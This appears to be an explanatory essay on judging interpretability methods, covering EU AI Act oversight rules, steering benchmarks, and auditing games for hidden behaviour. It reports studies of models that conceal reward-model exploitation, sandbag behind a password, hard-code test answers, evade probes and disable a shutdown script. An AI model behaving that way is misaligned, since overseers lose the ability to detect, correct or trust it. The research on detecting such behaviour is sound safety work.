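European law will soon require some people to make such decisions. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Having a person involved doesn't exempt a system from these rules. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that the Commission's draft guidelines classify systems by their intended purpose and treat human oversight as one of the requirements high-risk systems must meet.

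*Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", information that helps explain its output.

*Article 14*, in the same European Commission edition, requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

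*Article 86*, also from the European Commission, gives people who believe that a decision based on such a system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision, so it too would judge an explanation by what people can do with it.

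Most of this doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 shortly before they were due to apply. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

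The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk by their use doesn't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anybody can rely on the right before then.

The Act treats interpreting and overriding as separate abilities, and steering provides neither directly. A recruiter can override a ranking of job applicants by ignoring it, with no access to the model's activations. Knowing when to ignore it is harder. A provider might show that adding a vector changes the ranking, but this wouldn't help the recruiter recognise a bad ranking. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as something to take into account, so a provider might comply without any method that examines the model's internals,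 for instance by giving clear warnings about when the system is unreliable.

### Explanations that only experts or machines can read

These requirements suggest an objection to much of interpretability research. If only specialists or machines can understand a method's results, the person with the power to override the model has no basis for deciding whether to do so, and the method fails as oversight even if it is accurate.

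The objection is weaker for specialists, since an explanation has to suit its intended reader and an auditor may well be an expert. Under the Act, when a deployer uses AI to identify people remotely from their biometric data, at least two people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But expertise doesn't guarantee understanding, as the participants who misunderstood the slider showed.

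The usual defence of results that only machines can read is that AI investigators could read them. A single SAE in the 90-SAE study had about 16,000 features, and a large model has many layers. An AI system could examine all the features, run experiments and give the overseer a one-page report. The overseer would need to understand only the report.

However, a clear report can still be wrong. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune two kinds of software and explain their choices. When the models optimised compilers, which translate code for a computer to run, their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they adjusted the settings for training neural networks, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices succeeded. The explanations were coherent in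 both cases, so a reader could not have told from the writing which ones to believe. With only two tasks, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the models were explaining their own choices rather than another model's internals. Still, there is no obvious reason why an AI investigator's report would avoid this problem.

The reply is stronger if the overseer can check the report without repeating the investigation. Suppose an investigator reports that a hiring model marks down applicants who have taken a career break. The recruiter can submit two CVs that differ only in the break and compare the results, without knowing what an SAE is. Checking is harder when the model might hide the reported behaviour during a test. The overseer then has to rely on how often the investigator has been right in cases where somebody already knew the answer.

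The objection therefore applies to what the decision-maker sees, but not to every step before that. People can use Google's cyberattack probes well without reading the probes' weights, provided that those who receive the alarms know how often they are false. Researchers could test whether reports are understandable in this sense by giving overseers a mixture of sound and faulty reports and counting how many of the faulty ones they reject.

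## Practical usefulness

An overseer may understand a report on a model, check it and find it correct, yet gain nothing from it because reading the model's answers would have revealed the same thing. The criterion of practical usefulness takes this into account by comparing methods on a task outside interpretability:

usefulness = result with the method − result with the best simpler method

Causal efficacy doesn't measure how well a method works compared with the alternatives. In the instruction-following test by Cai and colleagues, for example, the steering vectors had an effect, but a sentence of instructions worked far better.

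A method can also be useful without steering anything. Google's cyberattack probes, for example, only read activations. Other methods help auditors decide what to test. Suppose an auditor browses a list of SAE features, notices one that seems to concern bribery, and confirms with ordinary prompts that the model offers bribes in negotiations. The SAE was useful if the auditor wouldn't otherwise have thought to test for bribery, even if the feature steers badly and its label is only roughly right.

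Steering is therefore one task among several, and the usual benchmarks for it don't closely match anything people need. For example, few developers want a model that mentions coffee in every answer. Such benchmarks matter only as proxies for something else, so we have to ask how good they are as proxies.

### Proxy tasks at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues made the best-known case for grading by usefulness in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It dropped that aim, partly because progress had disappointed them and partly because newer models behave in ways that are worth investigating now. The team's overall goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well, and it recommends working towards this in steps:

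1. Choose a "North Star", a stepping stone towards that goal, such as detecting deception in future AI systems.
2. Choose a proxy task, which is something measurable on today's models. One example is catching a model that lies about having faked the tests of its code.
3. Ask whether success at the task would really make you believe that you had moved closer to the North Star. If not, choose another task.
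4. Try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. Develop something new only when they fail.

Here, steering is one of the simple methods to try. It can also serve as the proxy task, but only when the North Star requires controlling a model, as when Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested.

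One of the team's own investigations needed no access to activations. Models solving maths problems on a computer learned that they would be shut down if they asked for the next problem, and some found and disabled the shutdown script. To find out whether this was a sign of a drive for self-preservation, the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

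That is a good but limited result for the simplest-first rule. Google DeepMind notes that Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The explanation may therefore be right for Gemini but not for those models.

### What reconstruction error left open

The team's main evidence for proxy tasks is its own experience with SAEs, which it studied for much of 2024. It had judged them mostly by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. Eliminating the reconstruction error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic. New designs kept reducing it, but nobody could say what people could now do with an SAE as a result, or how much lower the error had to go.

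The Google DeepMind team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that probes built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues showed that this was mostly false. Results were also poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team mentions one partial exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, although they did worse than those methods on English-only data.

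SAEs did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers used them to find features that respond to names the model knows facts about. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but that people who already know what they are looking for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method. The team cut back its SAE research because the benefits didn't seem to justify the field's investment.

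A steering benchmark would have supported the decision to cut back on SAEs, since they scored badly on AxBench, but it wouldn't have shown what SAEs are good for. AxBench supplies the concept in advance, so a method gets no credit for finding a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

### Tests of understanding

Google DeepMind argues that proxy tasks can test understanding directly, in response to the worry that they reduce interpretability to a set of narrow scores and leave understanding out. In an auditing game, for instance, researchers have to discover a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. A task can also be as simple as making a falsifiable prediction, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user.

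Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando ran a test of this kind on the features for familiar names, which they came across while studying hallucinations with SAEs. They guessed that the model uses these features to determine whether it has enough information to answer. If so, steering with them should make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names or decline easy questions about familiar ones, and steering produced both effects.

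The team regards this as good evidence because Obeso and Ferrando found the features through a search that made no reference to declining questions. A vector optimised to interfere with a model's tendency to say "I don't know" would have proved little, since there are many ways to do that.

In another project, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They suspected that the original model could already backtrack from a mistake but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the original model write the text, used the reasoning-trained model only to signal when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning-trained model's performance. Steering was essential to the experiment, but the result to grade was their prediction about what training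 had added.

The team expects a proposed method to be compared with simpler methods, but an explanation of a phenomenon only has to make non-trivial predictions that come true. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the pragmatic position broader than the definition of usefulness above. An explanation can pass by correctly predicting an intervention's effect even if the intervention is worse than prompting. In such cases the team is grading by faithfulness or predictive power, while also requiring that the phenomenon matter for safety.

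### Actionability

Orgad and colleagues have a similar aim but accept a wider range of uses. For research to be actionable, it must lead to decisions that people wouldn't otherwise have made, but those decisions can serve any purpose outside interpretability. Better performance counts as well as better safety. Some safety researchers would object to counting performance, because improving it may speed up the development of dangerous systems.

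They rate research on how precisely it describes an action to take (concreteness) and how well that action has been tested (validation). "The refusal direction could inform safety work" scores low on both. "Subtract this vector at layer 12 when a medical question is refused" is concrete but untested. It would score high on validation only after a trial in which the model answered more legitimate questions without answering more harmful ones.

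Their main complaint about current practice is that interpretability methods are compared only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". On AxBench, for example, ReFT-r1 did well compared with probes and SAEs but much worse than prompting on the larger model.

They also propose separate measures for separate kinds of action:

| Kind of action | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
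| Changing a model's output | A developer reduces needless refusals | Gain over prompting and fine-tuning, causal correctness, transfer to other models, side effects |
| Deciding how to use a model | A doctor decides whether to trust a diagnosis | Quality of people's decisions, understandability, stability of the explanations |
| Shaping policy | A regulator checks that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism | Whether it makes governance feasible, at less cost than blunt measures such as pausing deployment |

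Steering scores are directly relevant only to the first row, and they cover only part of what Orgad and colleagues want measured there. They can't show whether a doctor makes better decisions, and a vector that induces the behaviour does little to help a regulator confirm that a mechanism is absent.

Researchers disagree about how far the field already meets this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts thinks the sceptics are unfair and lists successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that beat the state of the art. The discovery of induction heads, the components that continue repeated sequences, later helped researchers design better alternatives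 to the standard language-model architecture. Potts also mentions improved steering, but most of the examples are about designing better models. Orgad and colleagues add a case that required no change to a model, in which Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

Such lists establish that interpretability can be useful, though not how often it is, because they leave out the projects that led nowhere.

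Orgad and colleagues also argue that real applications are evidence that a finding is genuine and not an artefact of the analysis. This is doubtful for at least one of their examples, because an application, like steering, can work for reasons other than the explanation that inspired it. They count ROME, a method for editing facts, among the concrete and well-validated results, and credit it to the idea that MLPs store facts like entries in a dictionary. But Hase and colleagues found that ROME could install a false fact at almost any layer, regardless of where the tracing method had located the true one.

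### The case for curiosity

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) is the main defence of research with no application in view. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which interpretability techniques will lead to something people can act on, so selecting techniques on that basis now may discard the ones that would have mattered most. One reader of the Google DeepMind post went further, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

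The discovery of induction heads supports Bau's view. Induction heads are a standard example of a useful discovery, but researchers found them while trying to understand how small transformers work, and a grader who asked for an immediate application would have marked that work down.

Neither group of pragmatists rejects the argument outright. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible, but don't ask every project to be useful at once. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and reports disagreement within the team about how much of it to do. Its claim is about what the next researcher to enter the field should work on. Many researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work most, so the team expects that there is already too much of it. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks,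 and then looking for a task that the findings help with.

Two weeks would have been too short for some successful work. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tends to explore first and use objective tasks only as a final check. In one project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. They found a direction that seemed to represent it, and only then asked a measurable question, which was whether holding the model at a high value along that direction would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. That may be true, but the claim about judgement is hard to test because people usually infer good judgement from good results.

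In projects like this, steering comes at the end, after researchers have found a direction to steer with. If they had used steering to rank ideas from the start, they would probably have abandoned the question before finding one.

### The case for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim that Google DeepMind's team gave up. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture may be wrong. A debugger, which lets the programmer watch the whole program run, quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. This matters most when rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be hiding its aims.

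Gao also argues that understanding stays useful for longer than a fix does, because AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works have some chance of knowing when it will stop working, which people who found it by trial and error do not. This applies to steering vectors as much as to any other fix.

Gao wants to measure methods with stricter tests of faithfulness instead of practical tasks. In one such test, researchers replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations of its features, and check whether the model still works. In another, they apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker ones for now and can measure progress by how strict a test their methods pass.

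There has been some progress by this standard. GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John, published in 2022, has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's group can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in new models that it trained to have few connections, so the comparison is inexact. Gao expects, but hasn't shown, that the techniques will extend to existing models.

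A commenter on Gao's essay questions whether the goal is attainable at all, since nobody can hold every detail of a large model in mind. Even the answer to a single question, they argue, is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it, and self-repair makes that difficult to establish in practice. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, they say it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. Google DeepMind wants ambitious work, like pragmatic work, to be judged by its results on tasks.

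Some researchers have recently become more optimistic about understanding neural networks completely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. On this view, most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and researchers can study them directly without an SAE. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarises Goodfire's supporting evidence. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single identifiable function, and automated explanations predicted when neurons would fire.

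If Goodfire is right, the ambitious programme requires far fewer resources than its critics assume. But accurate explanations of when a neuron fires are weak evidence by themselves, since Heap and colleagues found that SAE features in randomised models could also have accurate labels. None of these three results demonstrates steering or improves performance on an outside task, so people who grade methods by either would need further experiments.

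### Rival explanations for a proxy's success

Joshi and colleagues agree with the pragmatists that reconstruction error is weak evidence of what an SAE has found, but argue that success on a proxy task has a similar weakness. It supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal, so pragmatists can't avoid the problem of identifiability by measuring results.

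A lie detector that scores perfectly on a set of test conversations may have found something that is present whenever a model intends to deceive, or it may only be responding to phrases such as "I should lie now" in the model's reasoning. If every lie in the test set comes with such a phrase, both kinds of detector would score perfectly, but only the first would catch a model that lies without writing one. Adding lies without these phrases to the test set would separate the two.

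The Google DeepMind team gives this example as a warning to readers. It tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy could fail to track the goal and to test on different kinds of data. Joshi and colleagues demand a more formal version of these checks, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

They still disagree about whether informal checks are enough. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which assumptions would guarantee that a finding generalises, so that they can predict failures before deployment. They attribute the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar inputs to training data that hadn't varied enough to determine which features should generalise. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the experiment. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about how concepts vary in the data, and these may be hard to verify for a large model. For now, the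 argument gives researchers more reason to distrust a single proxy than to replace proxies with theory.

By their account, steering requires less precise knowledge than editing a fact, and a classifier requires less still, since it can work even if its features mix many concepts. A method useful for detection may therefore be useless for editing, and a high steering score isn't enough to tell whether it can do either.

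### Goodhart's law

A proxy can also be sound at first but become less reliable as people optimise for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

The standard SAE objective provides an example. Suppose that every cheerful text in the training data is also about holidays, and that the model represents cheerfulness as (1, 0) and holidays as (0, 1). These texts all have the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each concept reconstructs this activation perfectly using two entries of 1, which add up to 2. An SAE with a single feature halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), also reconstructs it perfectly, using one entry of 1.41. The second SAE gets a better score because it has the same error and a smaller sparsity penalty, but its single feature doesn't separate cheerfulness from holidays.

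Steering scores are no safer, as Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways showed.

The problem is worse if developers train a model against an interpretability signal. If they penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, it may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. Another reply to Gao argues that this limits how useful pragmatic methods can be. Developers can slow the process by using the signal only to choose between training procedures. The reply suggests that a deeper understanding might hold up better, because developers could correct the cause of the problem instead of suppressing the signal.

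Pragmatists and their opponents respond to Goodhart's law in much the same way, by changing the measure when it fails. Google DeepMind uses the North Star to decide when a proxy has stopped working, and Gao expects to replace flawed metrics with stronger ones. Both approaches depend on somebody noticing the failure, which is easier when the measure is a task with a known answer that the method's developers haven't seen than when it is a score they can watch while they tune the method.

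It also helps to grade a method by a different measure from the one used to train it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training objective was reconstruction, the measure that had misled researchers about SAEs. But they also tested whether the descriptions helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the descriptions did better than the baselines. The descriptions therefore passed a test of practical usefulness that didn't require them to steer behaviour.

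### Priorities at the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, long associated with the ambitious programme, used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms in neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science on how models think and generalise.

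These priorities don't support using steering as the general measure. A monitor needs to make accurate predictions. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real computer system needs a faithful explanation of that event, and may steer the model to test a possible explanation. A steering vector that prevents such attacks would be valuable, but it could work without revealing what caused the original attack.

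Anthropic's work on reading activations supports the same view. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. They compare it with earlier versions by how reliably it reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. When a model answers "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", for example, the lens should show Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The results are preliminary, but the test is reasonable for a tool meant to reveal unspoken reasoning.

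Lindsey also gives a reason to expect the simplest methods to become less adequate. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind's team could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what it wrote. As models write down less of what matters, reading their text will explain less, and methods that read activations can become more useful by comparison even if they don't improve.

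## Audits for hidden behaviour

AxBench supplies the concept to steer towards, but an auditor often can't name one, because the aim is to find a flaw that nobody has noticed yet. For example, even a vector that strongly steers a model towards flattery doesn't help an auditor who hasn't thought of flattery.

Steering with every SAE feature in turn wouldn't solve the problem, because amplifying a flattery feature should make almost any model flatter its users, even one that otherwise never does.

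An auditor can steer a model without specifying the flaw, for example by steering it towards honesty and then asking about its faults. The method should then be scored on whether the auditor reaches the right answer, not on how honest the replies sound. Researchers can check the answer only if they already know it, so they plant a flaw in a model and see whether investigators who know nothing about the flaw can find it. They call the exercise an auditing game and the flawed model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

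### Games with human teams

Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. During training, a second model, the reward model, often scores a language model's replies, and mistakes in the scoring can encourage bad habits. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit dozens of these mistakes, including an unexplained preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them discovered its hidden aim.

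*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams in an auditing game identified the model's hidden aim by inspecting which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active, though SAEs were only one of several techniques in the game. This is good evidence that SAEs can help people find a flaw they have no name for. It doesn't establish how much the SAEs added, which would require rerunning the game without them, with people who don't already know the answer.

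Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't use activations. The investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which the investigators knew what kind of flaw to look for. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it can, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. A red team prepared five models. Two imitated a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password, one on many tests and the other only on hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had trained two of them to behave oddly, for instance by overusing double negatives, to try to cause false alarms.

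The investigators, called the blue team, classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90 per cent for every model that wasn't sandbagging, and the only model they would have deployed was a sandbagger. Deception probes had flagged that model on many of the tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones, so they didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

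The blue team then had 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models. They identified the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one innocent model, but they stopped suspecting the other sandbagger, so they finished with two of five right. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the innocent models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They tried SAEs only after they knew which models were sandbagging. The results looked promising, but they are weak evidence about whether SAEs would have changed the blue team's conclusions.

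### AuditBench

Games with human teams are slow, and each team can play only once. AuditBench replaces the team with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times with different tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in particular situations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or uncritical praise reserved for researchers at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways: they trained some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

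Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. The milder version used examples of replies that reveal nothing, and the tougher version also included confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most settings it had one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens it wrote ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each setting, for a total of 896 audits per setting.

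| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text without the usual chat markers. Prefilling forces the model's reply to begin with words the investigator chooses. The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results. The improvement came from the helper, since the same three techniques succeeded in only 34.5 to 35.0 per cent of audits when the investigator had to write its own inputs, no better than chat alone.

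The five tools that use the model's internals were less successful. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the tougher training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

The best tool's lead also depends on how the models were made. That tool, text completion with a helper, succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of audits on the two types of document-trained model. Its overall score was 58.0 per cent, which implies only about 31 per cent on conversation-trained models. Chat alone reached 33.5 per cent on the conversation-trained models with the milder training. On those with the tougher training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by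 more than 2.1 points. A model that learned its flaw from documents may well reproduce something like those documents when continuing a text. The tool's success therefore seems to depend on how researchers planted the flaw, and it may be much less useful for a flaw that arose differently.

AuditBench grades tools by practical usefulness, with chat alone as the baseline, which is the right comparison for an auditor deciding what to use. But nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right, and every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw. A tool that turned up many imaginary flaws along with the real one could therefore score well and still lead a team to report flaws in models that have none, as happened in the sandbagging game.

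### Steering towards honesty

Honesty steering is the only AuditBench tool that Sheshadri and colleagues describe as uniformly harmful. To make the steering vector, they ran each model on an honest and a dishonest version of the same conversation and subtracted one activation from the other. They then added the vector at every token, and the investigator could compare the steered reply with the normal one.

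The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Suppose a model's real flaw is that it flatters people, but under steering it says it secretly manipulates them into sharing personal data. The investigator sees no such admission in the unsteered reply, takes the difference as a clue, and uses much of its limited budget following a false lead. Without the tool, it might have noticed the flattery in a few ordinary conversations.

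Sheshadri and colleagues chose this vector's strength on 12 of the models by how often the steered replies gave strong evidence of the true behaviour while staying coherent. That test is more demanding than scoring only how candid the replies sounded, which might have rated the vector highly. The investigator still did worse with the tool, because the replies mixed true evidence with false confessions and the investigator couldn't tell them apart.

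The fault may lie with this vector rather than with the idea. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in some code, and the person affected asks about it. The original Llama model answered each question both honestly and dishonestly, and a probe trained on the two sets of activations supplied the direction v and a threshold m. Their first steering method changes only the tokens that fall below the threshold:

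h ← h + (s − h·v)v  if h·v < m

Here v has length one, h·v is the activation's component along v, and s is the target. If the threshold is 2 and the target is 5, a token with a component of 1 is moved to 5, and a token with a component of 3 does not change. Their second method reflects components below the threshold across it, so at a strength of 1 the first token would move from 1 to 3.

With either method, the investigator found the planted behaviour in about 83 to 91 per cent of audits. Herbster and colleagues report 35 to 39 per cent with AuditBench's own honesty tool and 42 to 44 per cent for an investigator without steering. They credit both the new examples and the selective steering, but their audit results don't separate the effects of the two. They also tested only document-trained models, on which text completion with a helper is about as successful. It is unknown whether the new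 vector would help on conversation-trained models, where almost everything else fails.

Their other measurements suggest that a steering benchmark would be a poor guide to choosing an audit method. The first method scored 77 out of 100 on their honesty test and the second scored 62, but the audit results for both fell within the same narrow range. The first method also cut Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 82 to 66 per cent. That would be a serious defect in a model people rely on, but an auditor who only wants the model to confess can tolerate it.

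### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested most of the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour from that alone. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour checked whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't improve the investigator's results, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

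This is partly because the investigator often didn't use its tools or used them poorly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it used prefilling, it tended to choose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract investigators. One tool offered summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that works through 106 prepared scenarios, many of them about sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60. An overall score doesn't show this difference, and an auditor with time for several approaches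 might want Petri despite its below-average result.

The remaining difficulty is inferring the right hypothesis from the evidence, and the SAE results include a success and a failure. One document-trained model's responses were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this flaw in one of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the flaw in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs using activation oracles and in 15 using text completion with a helper. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so all these figures may be higher than they would be on a fresh model.

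Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers and presenting the result as a complete solution. An SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems was active, which was a strong hint. But the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for hard-coded answers.

In the successful case, ordinary conversation confirmed what the feature's label had suggested, so nobody needed to steer with the feature. In the failed case, better steering might not have helped, because the investigator already had the relevant information and needed a better idea of what it meant.

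This makes it hard to say whether a low score is due to the tool or the investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger investigators may depend less on how researchers package a tool. If so, SAEs and other tools with long, noisy output could rise in the ranking without any change to the tools.

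### Secrets and self-reports

Investigators can also try to get the answer from the model more directly, by tricking it into revealing the answer or by translating its activations into words. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on three families of models. The first gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The second followed instructions written in a code but wouldn't reveal them. The third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A small language model, acting as auditor, tried to guess each secret.

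When the auditor asked directly, prefilling was the most effective technique. The models had learned to refuse, but many completed a sentence that began "My secret is:". Prefilling and writing the user's messages both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender, but almost nothing worked on the secret word.

The logit lens and SAEs also helped the auditor, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without thinking about the secret, which leaves little to find in its activations. Both methods helped more on ordinary questions, where the model had to use what it knew. As a check, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kind of information from the original model, which had no secret. This generally didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor. It did help with the coded instructions, which the original model could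 already partly decode.

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They suit audits better than probes do because an auditor can ask an open question without first choosing a concept. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Activation Oracles* that oracles match or exceed the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing tasks. AuditBench partly supports this. Oracles were among the best of the tools that use internals, along with a vector derived from prefills that draw out confessions. Each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours, but both did worse overall than the text-based tools with a helper.

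A more recent approach trains models to report on themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in nearly 600 models and trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, to make each model describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. On AuditBench, the standard investigator succeeded in 59 per cent of audits with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best tool that uses model internals.

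That 59 per cent is not directly comparable with the 58.0 per cent for text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues found a mistake in the data for their tougher training against confession, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. Shenoy and colleagues probably used the earlier models, since their figure for the next-best tool doesn't match the corrected results.

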